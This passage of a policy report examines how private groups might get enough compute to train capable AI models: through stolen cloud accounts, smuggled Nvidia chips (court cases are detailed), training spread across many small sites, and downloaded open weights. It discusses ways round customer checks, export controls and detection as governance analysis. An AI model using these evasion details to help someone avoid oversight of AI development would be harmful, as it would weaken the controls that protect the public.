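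Identity checks do not stop a thief who takes over someone else's account, because the rightful owner has already passed them. Cloud companies protect their buildings, machines and networks, but usually leave each customer to control who can log in. Heim and colleagues think standard precautions stop most opportunistic thieves but not expert, well-funded ones.

The cost of a large training run limits what a thief could do unnoticed with a stolen cloud account. Training a 10^25 FLOP model in 90 days would add about $440,000 a day to the victim's bill. Very few customers would overlook that, and those who might are large AI developers whose providers watch them closely. A thief could more plausibly train a small specialised model, since 10^23 FLOP costs about $390,000 in total. The best protection against this is the monitoring that Egan and Heim propose, because a sudden change in how an account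 uses its chips is visible whoever is logged in.

A group could also rent from a provider that has no duty to check. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about two-thirds of the cloud market. The rest is far more than a private group would need, and includes large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. If only one country imposed strict checks, the customers with the most to hide would be the first to leave. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks, much as access to American banks depends on following international rules against money laundering. But this would work only while the United States and its allies control the supply of chips.

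A group that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check its identity. Heim and colleagues raise this problem mainly for large technology companies that train models in their own data centres. They suggest inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, though officials would first have to know that the data centre existed.

### The objections to checking customers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, arguing that identity checks are costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse of cloud services. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, which supports the point about cost.

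The Chamber also has a good case that the checks would be ineffective against ordinary hacking. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a few hours, and can open an account with a stolen card. A group training a large model has to keep thousands of chips for weeks and pay millions of dollars, which gives the provider more time and reason to look closely. Heim and colleagues do not defend checks on every customer. They say their own proposal avoids most of the burden because it would affect only a few providers and a few very large customers.

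Thresholds that exempt small customers also exempt a private group with $50 million. Egan and Heim mention a compromise, with light checks for everyone and a thorough investigation above the threshold. Another option would be to start thorough checks at a lower level, such as 10^24 FLOP. Even a $40,000 investigation would add only about 1% to a $3.9 million order. It would be harder to decide which of the many start-ups at that level to worry about.

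Cloud companies also doubt that they can find out what the rules would require them to report. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for companies that run internet infrastructure, asked the government to let providers rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. This would suit lawful developers, and a provider can't see how a customer tests its model or protects the weights. A criminal group would lie, but a signed statement would still give the provider clear grounds to close the account if its technical records contradicted the statement.

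Privacy is the other main objection. Egan and Heim argue that counting chip-hours reveals nothing about a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues propose that providers report a customer to the government only if they reasonably suspect a violation. These are strong answers for technical data, but weaker ones for the personal details of directors and owners, and for any scheme in which rival companies pool their records.

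Foreign governments are also concerned that an American rule would send information about their companies to Washington. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the plan threatened trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers should instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would confirm that a report had been made.

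This arrangement would have a practical advantage in dealing with private groups. If a Japanese sect rented chips from an American company, Japan's police could visit its offices and question its members, whereas the Commerce Department could only have the account closed. But the sect would not report itself, so the arrangement would depend on the American provider noticing the missing report and someone in Tokyo following it up.

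## Chip-smuggling prosecutions, 2025 and 2026

A group that doesn't want a cloud provider looking at its bills could buy its own chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a series of people with sending Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls, and the court records show how easily private buyers can get thousands of chips against the government's wishes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases. The three largest prosecutions by value are Operation Gatekeeper in Houston, the Supermicro case in New York and the case against Greg Lui in Los Angeles. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the charges are still allegations.

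### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", the US attorney said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

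The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the details from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo. The documents contain no accusation that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The first order, for $10.8 million, was for 60 circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The buyer behind the next order, worth $55.6 million, was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that The Wire China links to a mainland firm called Shengda.

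The export-control agency BIS stopped part of that order at Atlanta in February 2025, but Hsu carried on by another route. In early May, agents received a tip about Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, sent an undercover agent to look, and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. They paid it into a government-controlled bank account and arrived with three lorries to collect the chips, which the agents then detained.

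Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Both have pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates the alleged offences from November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase, so the network may have been operating before Hsu became involved.

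On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of the two chip models Hsu had been smuggling. The judge at first ordered the government to hand over White House records about that decision, but withdrew the demand in June 2026, in an order that also delayed the trial (Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026)). Hsu's own sentencing was due in February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

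Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report by Covering Katy. At Hsu's prices, that is about 2,200 chips, or less than a third of what he ordered. Investigators also seized chips worth more than $50 million. Some of these may not have been Hsu's, since a supplier in Massachusetts was sending chips to the same warehouse.

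### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with diverting AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The server maker is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the company is not a defendant and has since cut ties with all three men.

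Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion is the total the company bought, although news reports often describe all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors have put a value on the diverted servers only for those few weeks.

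The Justice Department describes the buyers only as customers in China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Alibaba denies receiving them.

Two checks should have exposed the scheme early. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the intermediary's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, and the Commerce Department did its own inspection that December. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants deceived the inspectors both times. The indictment says that one of the company's auditors was staying with a buyer at the time. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for the Commerce inspection, which gave prosecutors unusually direct evidence. Inspectors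 who count servers in a warehouse can evidently be deceived, which is one argument for proposals to verify chips' locations through the chips themselves.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in the autumn of 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

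Taiwan has started its own prosecutions. Investigators there searched the homes of six people over shipments of Supermicro servers. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China. If each server held the usual eight chips, those 74 servers contained about 590.

### The case against Greg Lui

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology supplier near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) says he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. An FBI official said Lui allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government. This is the only one of the three cases in which investigators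 have publicly named a state as the buyer.

The alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024. Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exporters could send them without a licence until November 2026.

The indictment relies on bank records and emails. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), in one transaction Lui ordered 27 servers containing H100s for about $7.6 million, and soon after they left for Kuala Lumpur, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Such large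 payments to a computer dealer left a clear trail, but the arrest came almost two years after the last of them.

### Smaller cases and an open investigation

Other prosecutions involve smaller sums. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, over tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips (Justice Department, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). That November, prosecutors in Tampa charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested*). Prosecutors say the company that bought the chips in the Tampa case, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three more people over an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand (NTD, *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged*, 2026).

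The maximum sentence for conspiring to violate the export controls is 20 years, but courts can be much more lenient. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for such a conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

The investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, could prove bigger than most of these cases, though nobody has been charged. It began in 2024, after the company started importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia. According to a government statement cited in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department spotted suspicious activity through its own monitoring, asked Nvidia for its sales records and inspected Megaspeed in person. By June 2025 Nvidia had put the company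 on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal investigation.

### What the chips could do

At about $30,000 a chip, a common rule of thumb, the $160 million in the Gatekeeper case would buy about 5,300 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed in earlier calculations, those chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 55 days. Prices in the court documents are close to the $30,000 rule of thumb. Hsu agreed to pay about $23,000 per chip for chips mounted on circuit boards. Lui's 27 servers cost about $35,000 per chip, assuming eight chips in each, but that price included the rest of the server.

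The table takes the number of chips from the Gatekeeper documents and uses Lui's price for the other two cases. It treats every chip as an H100, although some of the Supermicro servers held newer and faster chips.

| Purchase | Value | Approximate chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper: first order | $10.8 million | 480 | 20 months |
| Gatekeeper: estimated to have reached China | $50 million | 2,200 | 133 days |
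| Gatekeeper: everything ordered | $160 million | 7,000 | 42 days |
| Lui: alleged total | $300 million | 8,500 | 34 days |
| Supermicro: late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 14,500 | 20 days |

Hsu's first order alone could do 10^23 FLOP, the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for biological models, in six days.

These are upper limits on what a buyer could do, because the 7,000 chips would also need servers, fast networking, about 9 megawatts of power and engineers to keep them running. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled parts is a "nonstarter", partly because it doesn't repair or support restricted products. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the lack of support would handicap anyone without experienced engineers.

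### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The bottom of that range now looks too low, because one dealer, Earthmade, received $176 million from Malaysia in ten months, enough to buy about 5,000 chips at the price of Lui's 27 servers.

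The chips that prosecutors say reached China in the three large cases total about 25,000 over roughly two and a half years. If the middle estimate is right, most smuggled chips have not appeared in any prosecution. The gap would be smaller if most of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers also went to China, since that sum would buy about 70,000 chips at Lui's price.

Grunewald told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists, such as owners of ordinary trading companies who notice how much money they can make by reselling chips. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the main case for compute governance, was struck that Hsu's scheme ran through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore, and wondered how many similar schemes existed.

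BIS has limited resources for detecting chip smuggling. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, which covered licensing and enforcement for all controlled products, from chips to machine tools. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved servers worth more than twice that amount in about three weeks. According to The Wire China, BIS has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025, including two officials who worked on limiting China's technological advances and whom the administration reportedly forced out.

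The agency has also had trouble with its largest known investigation, into Megaspeed. In 2025, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the investigators, the agency paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and the Justice Department then took over. Some officials thought the handover might have delayed efforts to stop shipments, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. That report did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision.

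More money would help, but some of the evidence cost little to get. An informant exposed the New Jersey warehouse, and Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would pay people who report violations, possibly with a share of the penalty. Heim thinks the government should require sellers to do more checks but accept that it can't stop all smuggling at a reasonable cost.

### Small sellers

The cases are good evidence that private people can move data-centre quantities of chips. Hsu's company had almost no assets, yet he persuaded one of the world's biggest computer makers to sell him thousands of restricted chips. Gong's company provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. None of these people worked for a large chip company or had a government's logistical support.

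A private group that wanted to train a model in the United States would have had an easier task than Hsu, who had to lie to Lenovo because his customer was in Shenzhen. If the customer had been an American company, as he claimed, the first order of 480 H100s would have been lawful, no one would have had to get the chips past customs, and the seller would have needed to check only that the buyer could pay.

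The smuggled quantities would also matter more to a sect or crime syndicate than to a leading AI developer. Heim doubts that schemes of this size could supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that frontier development takes, but thinks the chips may go to research institutes or military users with smaller needs. A sect or crime syndicate that wants a fixed capability would also have smaller needs. The 3,250 chips it would need for a 10^25 FLOP training run are about 2% of the middle estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024.

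### Buyers in China

But Hsu had buyers who could pay him more than $50 million. A private group would have to come up with that money itself, which Aum Shinrikyo and the Prince Group could have done but most criminals could not. It would also have to compete with Chinese companies for the same illegal supply, unless it operated somewhere it could buy chips lawfully.

The buyers also had protection that a private group would usually lack. Once the chips were in China, American officials couldn't seize them, and the Chinese authorities had little reason to enforce an American law. A cluster of several thousand chips wouldn't stand out among a large Chinese company's data centres. If a Japanese sect had the same cluster, Japanese police with grounds to act could search the building and take the hardware.

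Officials who discover a shipment a year after it reached Shenzhen can punish the middleman but not get the chips back. If they discover that a private group in a cooperative country bought 3,250 chips, they may still be able to stop the training run or seize the model. They would have to act quickly, because a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 90 days on that many chips. Hsu bought chips for seven months before agents emptied the warehouse, and Lui was arrested years after his alleged scheme began.

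The public hears only about schemes that investigators find, so these cases don't show that most smuggling is caught. Detection can limit the damage, as in Hsu's case, where agents stopped most of what he had ordered. But the $510 million of Supermicro servers had already gone by the time that scheme was caught.

### No known non-state end user

Prosecutors have not publicly identified a criminal enterprise, sect or armed group as the final user of the chips in any of these cases. The alleged buyers are the Chinese government in Lui's case, customers in China in the Supermicro case, and Chinese companies in Gatekeeper. But the buyer is not always the user. Fortune Global is a logistics company, so it probably bought the chips for someone else. When prosecutors announced the Gatekeeper case, they would not speculate about whether foreign governments were involved or what anyone was doing with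 the chips, KEDT reported.

Investigators clearly don't catch every smuggling scheme, so the absence of a private group from the prosecutions is not strong evidence that none has tried. If three private groups had each smuggled chips and investigators caught one scheme in ten, the chance that all three escaped would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Even if investigators caught half of all schemes, the chance would be one in eight.

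The absence is even weaker evidence because smuggling prosecutions can only find people who break export rules. A sect that bought its chips in the United States or Japan would ordinarily break none, so it would not appear among the defendants however good the investigators were. The middlemen in these cases show that a supply exists for groups the rules do cover, such as those under US sanctions, and there is no sign that Hsu or the others cared what their customers wanted the chips for.

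## Training a model across many small sites

A group that owns its chips has no cloud provider checking its bills, but it still has to house the chips. The 3,250 H100s that could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days would draw about 4 megawatts, and the case for governing compute rests partly on such sites being hard to hide. Researchers have now shown that small groups of chips in different places can train a single model over ordinary internet connections. If these methods work well enough at the relevant scale, they could help a private group avoid using one conspicuous site.

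### Why large runs have needed one building

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the model would predict that text better. To go faster, developers run many copies of the model at once, called replicas, and give each a different part of the batch. The replicas must combine their adjustments before the next step, or they would gradually become different models.

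Pooling the adjustments moves a lot of data, because every replica has to exchange them at every step and they take up tens of gigabytes even for a model with a few billion parameters. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), machines in a data centre exchange hundreds of gigabits a second and finish a step in under a second, while a single exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in the usual way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

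The usual method also makes every chip wait for the slowest, so one failure can halt the whole run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. Meta recovered each time because it owned all the machines and could restart from a saved copy of the model.

### Averaging less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues published the best-known solution, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), in 2023. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their results and start again from the same updated model.

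Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, set out the calculation. Call the shared model at the start of a round θ, and the version that site *i* has at the end of the round θ_i. With *k* sites, the average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_k)] ÷ k

In the simplest version, the new shared model is θ − αΔ, where α sets how far to move. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

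Sites that average their updates every 500 steps send one five-hundredth as much data as sites that average at every step, and Douillard and colleagues found that this lowered the model's quality only slightly. Developers can shrink the messages further by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round.

The method wastes some compute, because replicas that train apart learn partly conflicting things. Epoch AI, drawing on later experiments, estimates that going from one replica to eight wastes the equivalent of a third of the training compute. If the waste kept growing at that rate, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

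Avraham and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research divide the model so that each participant holds only a few of its layers. Someone with a single gaming chip can therefore take part, and nobody has the complete model.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, suits scattered hardware better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards the successful ones. Different machines can produce attempts independently, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how an open network of contributors trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Later tests suggested that the trained model was worse than the one it started from, though it is unclear whether scattered training was the cause.

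### Distributed and decentralised training

That caution about INTELLECT-2 comes from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), which also distinguishes two practices that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither has said how far apart the sites were. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute their own hardware without central coordination.

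According to Kryś and colleagues, no project had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, and the newer ones still rely on some central services. Pluralis, for example, runs a gatekeeper that admits new machines to the network. For now, identifiable companies run these projects. Training-compute thresholds place duties on a developer, so if nobody were in charge of a run, a regulator would have nobody to question. Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody could shut such a run down.

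A sect or crime syndicate that spread its own chips over several sites would be doing distributed rather than decentralised training, however small the sites were, because it would want to keep control of the model. Most of the public evidence comes from decentralised projects, which aim to share control. These projects show how well the technique works, but they are poor evidence about whether anyone could use it secretly. INTELLECT-1, for example, had a live public dashboard.

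### What the public runs have achieved

INTELLECT-1, a language model from a project led by the start-up Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Under the common rule that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, it took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Thirty contributors on three continents supplied up to 112 H100s at a time, and the run took 42 days in late 2024. The machines worked for about 38 minutes between exchanges of data. They spent 83% of the time computing when the sites were spread around the world, and 96% when all were in the United States.

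Covenant-72B was eight times larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that it had 72.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants did, and up to 20 contributed in any one round, each normally with eight or more of Nvidia's B200 chips. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160 B200s, less than half the 334 needed to exceed the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule. At the reported pace, the run would have taken about 80 days.

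Lidin and colleagues tested several models on the same exams. The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP totals for the last three models were calculated with the same rule.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
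| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Consilience (first run) | Over the internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| K2, from the LLM360 project | One data centre | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | One data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B also beat both data-centre models on one set of school science questions, but it trailed them on two tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models were trained on different data. The Covenant team probably had better public data than Meta had in 2023, when it released Llama-2-70B.

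The efficiency trend that Kembery cites implies that matching GPT-4 should now take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B used nearly that much but only matched a model considerably weaker than GPT-4. The trend reflects what skilled developers can achieve on average, so a private group training its first model should expect to do worse.

A newer, smaller run trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues described in July 2026. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and used 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs. Machines joined or left more than 1,200 times in 40 days. Each unit of computing power produced 63% as much training as it would have in a cluster of H100s, and Pluralis-8B learned almost as well as a matching model trained in the normal way.

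0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections in July 2025, before Covenant-72B. It has promised to repeat the training in public and release the weights. The parameter count alone is weak evidence of how much compute the run used, since a developer can train a very large model briefly.

### The distance from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change this ratio much. It used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a two-hundredth of the compute threshold in California and New York.

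Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Recent growth looks slower. The largest decentralised run grew eightfold in the 16 months from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, which is just under fivefold a year and no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

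Epoch AI thinks the main limit will be getting enough people to contribute chips, not bandwidth. It compares AI training with two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins move, was once fast enough to do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but are unlikely to catch up this decade.

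A well-funded developer can still do more in one place. In August 2026 the Marin project, an open effort that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on eleven cabinet-sized Nvidia systems. Those systems hold 792 chips and would do more than five times as much computing as the whole Covenant network did.

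### The simulated cost of passing the thresholds

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a developer could exceed every compute threshold now in law using hardware that no regulator has registered. The estimated cost is about $31 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for one of 10^26 FLOP.

These figures come from a simulation. Rahman extrapolated the efficiency losses of scattered training from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas to models 10 to 300 times as large. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest real test, did better than several of his assumptions. But he also assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on and is willing to keep training for up to two years.

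A run that passes a threshold in this way also produces a weaker model than a run with the same FLOP total in a single data centre. In the simulation, the $3.8 billion run yields a model no better than one trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. At $5.60 per chip-hour, a developer could rent that much compute for about $80 million. The cheaper run loses less, and its model is equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a single data centre.

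A private group could therefore consider the smaller run but hardly the larger one, which would cost nearly four times Aum Shinrikyo's reported wealth.

### Who gains

Distributed training is useful to large companies because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single data centres first. Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Google and Meta have published much of the research on training with less communication. Kryś and colleagues expect big companies to adopt any improvement quickly, so the methods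 give small developers no lasting advantage.

Training across many small sites lets universities, start-ups and volunteers pool hardware they already have, but their progress has been slower than they hoped. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the six most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, with the goal of matching o3, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, by the end of that year. That December, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs were still a thousand times smaller than frontier ones. Prime Intellect, which led INTELLECT-1, trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised cluster.

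A private group currently has little reason to scatter its chips, because no law in force in the EU, California or New York requires the owner of 3,250 H100s to register them. The main benefit would be avoiding a single site with a large power supply that neighbours or a utility company might ask about. But in Rahman's simulation, the scattered hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about three times as much as a single cluster. Scattering would make more sense if governments began registering clusters, and how much more would depend on the size threshold for registration.

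A run spread across many sites would also be harder to keep going. At the failure rate Meta recorded, a 10^25 FLOP run would be interrupted about 140 times. In one building a technician can swap in a spare part, but a group with dozens of sites would need someone trustworthy near each one, or have to leave broken machines idle. Even specialists have had trouble. When four of the twelve eight-chip servers then training INTELLECT-1 dropped out at once, its developers went back to a saved copy. The Covenant team had to change its training schedule partway through because too few participants had joined.

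These teams were small, with nine authors on the Covenant report and twelve on the Pluralis one, and much of the software is free. A rich group could afford to hire ten engineers but, as Aum did, would have difficulty finding people who had the right experience and could keep a secret. If the group posed as an ordinary start-up, its engineers would probably ask why it kept its chips in so many places.

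### Detectability and the quantity of compute

Kryś and colleagues warn that these methods will make training runs harder to detect. Officials looking for large buildings and heavy power use would find only modest computer rooms. Rahman adds that even after finding one, they might not be able to prove it was part of a larger run. Ansari notes that software that recognises AI training from a cloud provider's records also becomes less accurate when a run spans several providers.

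Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who have both written in favour of compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, so governments can watch what those companies buy. A secret developer, in their view, would need sites too large to hide and long fibre cables that would be conspicuous to lay. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model over ordinary computers was almost impossible.

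Since then, the argument about cables has weakened. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged data over ordinary internet lines and lost only about 5% of their time to communication, and by the end of 2025 Epoch AI considered training over the internet technically feasible even at frontier scale. The argument about ownership still holds, because spreading chips across many sites doesn't reduce the number a developer needs.

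Kryś and colleagues also argue that developers with the most chips will go on building the best models and that export controls will remain relevant, because reducing communication between sites changes how a developer can arrange its compute but does not let it use less. This is convincing for frontier models, since Chinese developers could not make up for a shortage of hundreds of thousands of chips by spreading the ones they had over more buildings.

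The loss of detectability matters more when a private group wants a fixed capability, because it doesn't need to lead the field. Each improvement in efficiency reduces the compute the group needs, and a smaller total is easier to divide among sites that nobody would notice. But the group would still have to buy the chips, and it would need more of them than for a single cluster because training across many sites wastes compute. A seller or a tax inspector could notice the orders wherever the chips ended up.

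The public runs may matter to such a group mainly because of the models they produce. Covenant-72B's developers released its weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model, so a group could download for free a model that would take about $1.9 million of rented computing to train. Pluralis, however, intends the finished weights to stay divided among the contributors, so that nobody can take the complete model.

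## Using and adapting models that others have trained

Private groups could download far stronger models than Covenant-72B. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Vietnamese news report *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (CafeF, 2026). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. On 3 December the researcher Sebastian Raschka, who tracks open models, ranked it first among them and placed it a few months behind the best closed models (HeadTopics, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*).

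The download is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Anyone who has it can skip the training run, which would require thousands of chips, megawatts of power and engineers who might ask questions. They still have to run the model and, if it doesn't quite suit their purpose, fine-tune it by training it a little further on examples of the work it should do.

### What each job costs

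Training a strong model from scratch still takes a lot of compute. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers compared it with four other recent open-weight models, and it ranked first or second on most of the coding and office-work tests but was weaker at expert science.

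A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government programme, had a similar compute budget. Its developers planned for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Other developers use much more compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for the first stage of training, followed by about four weeks of reinforcement learning on some 10,500. More than two-thirds of Beam's chip time went into reinforcement learning.

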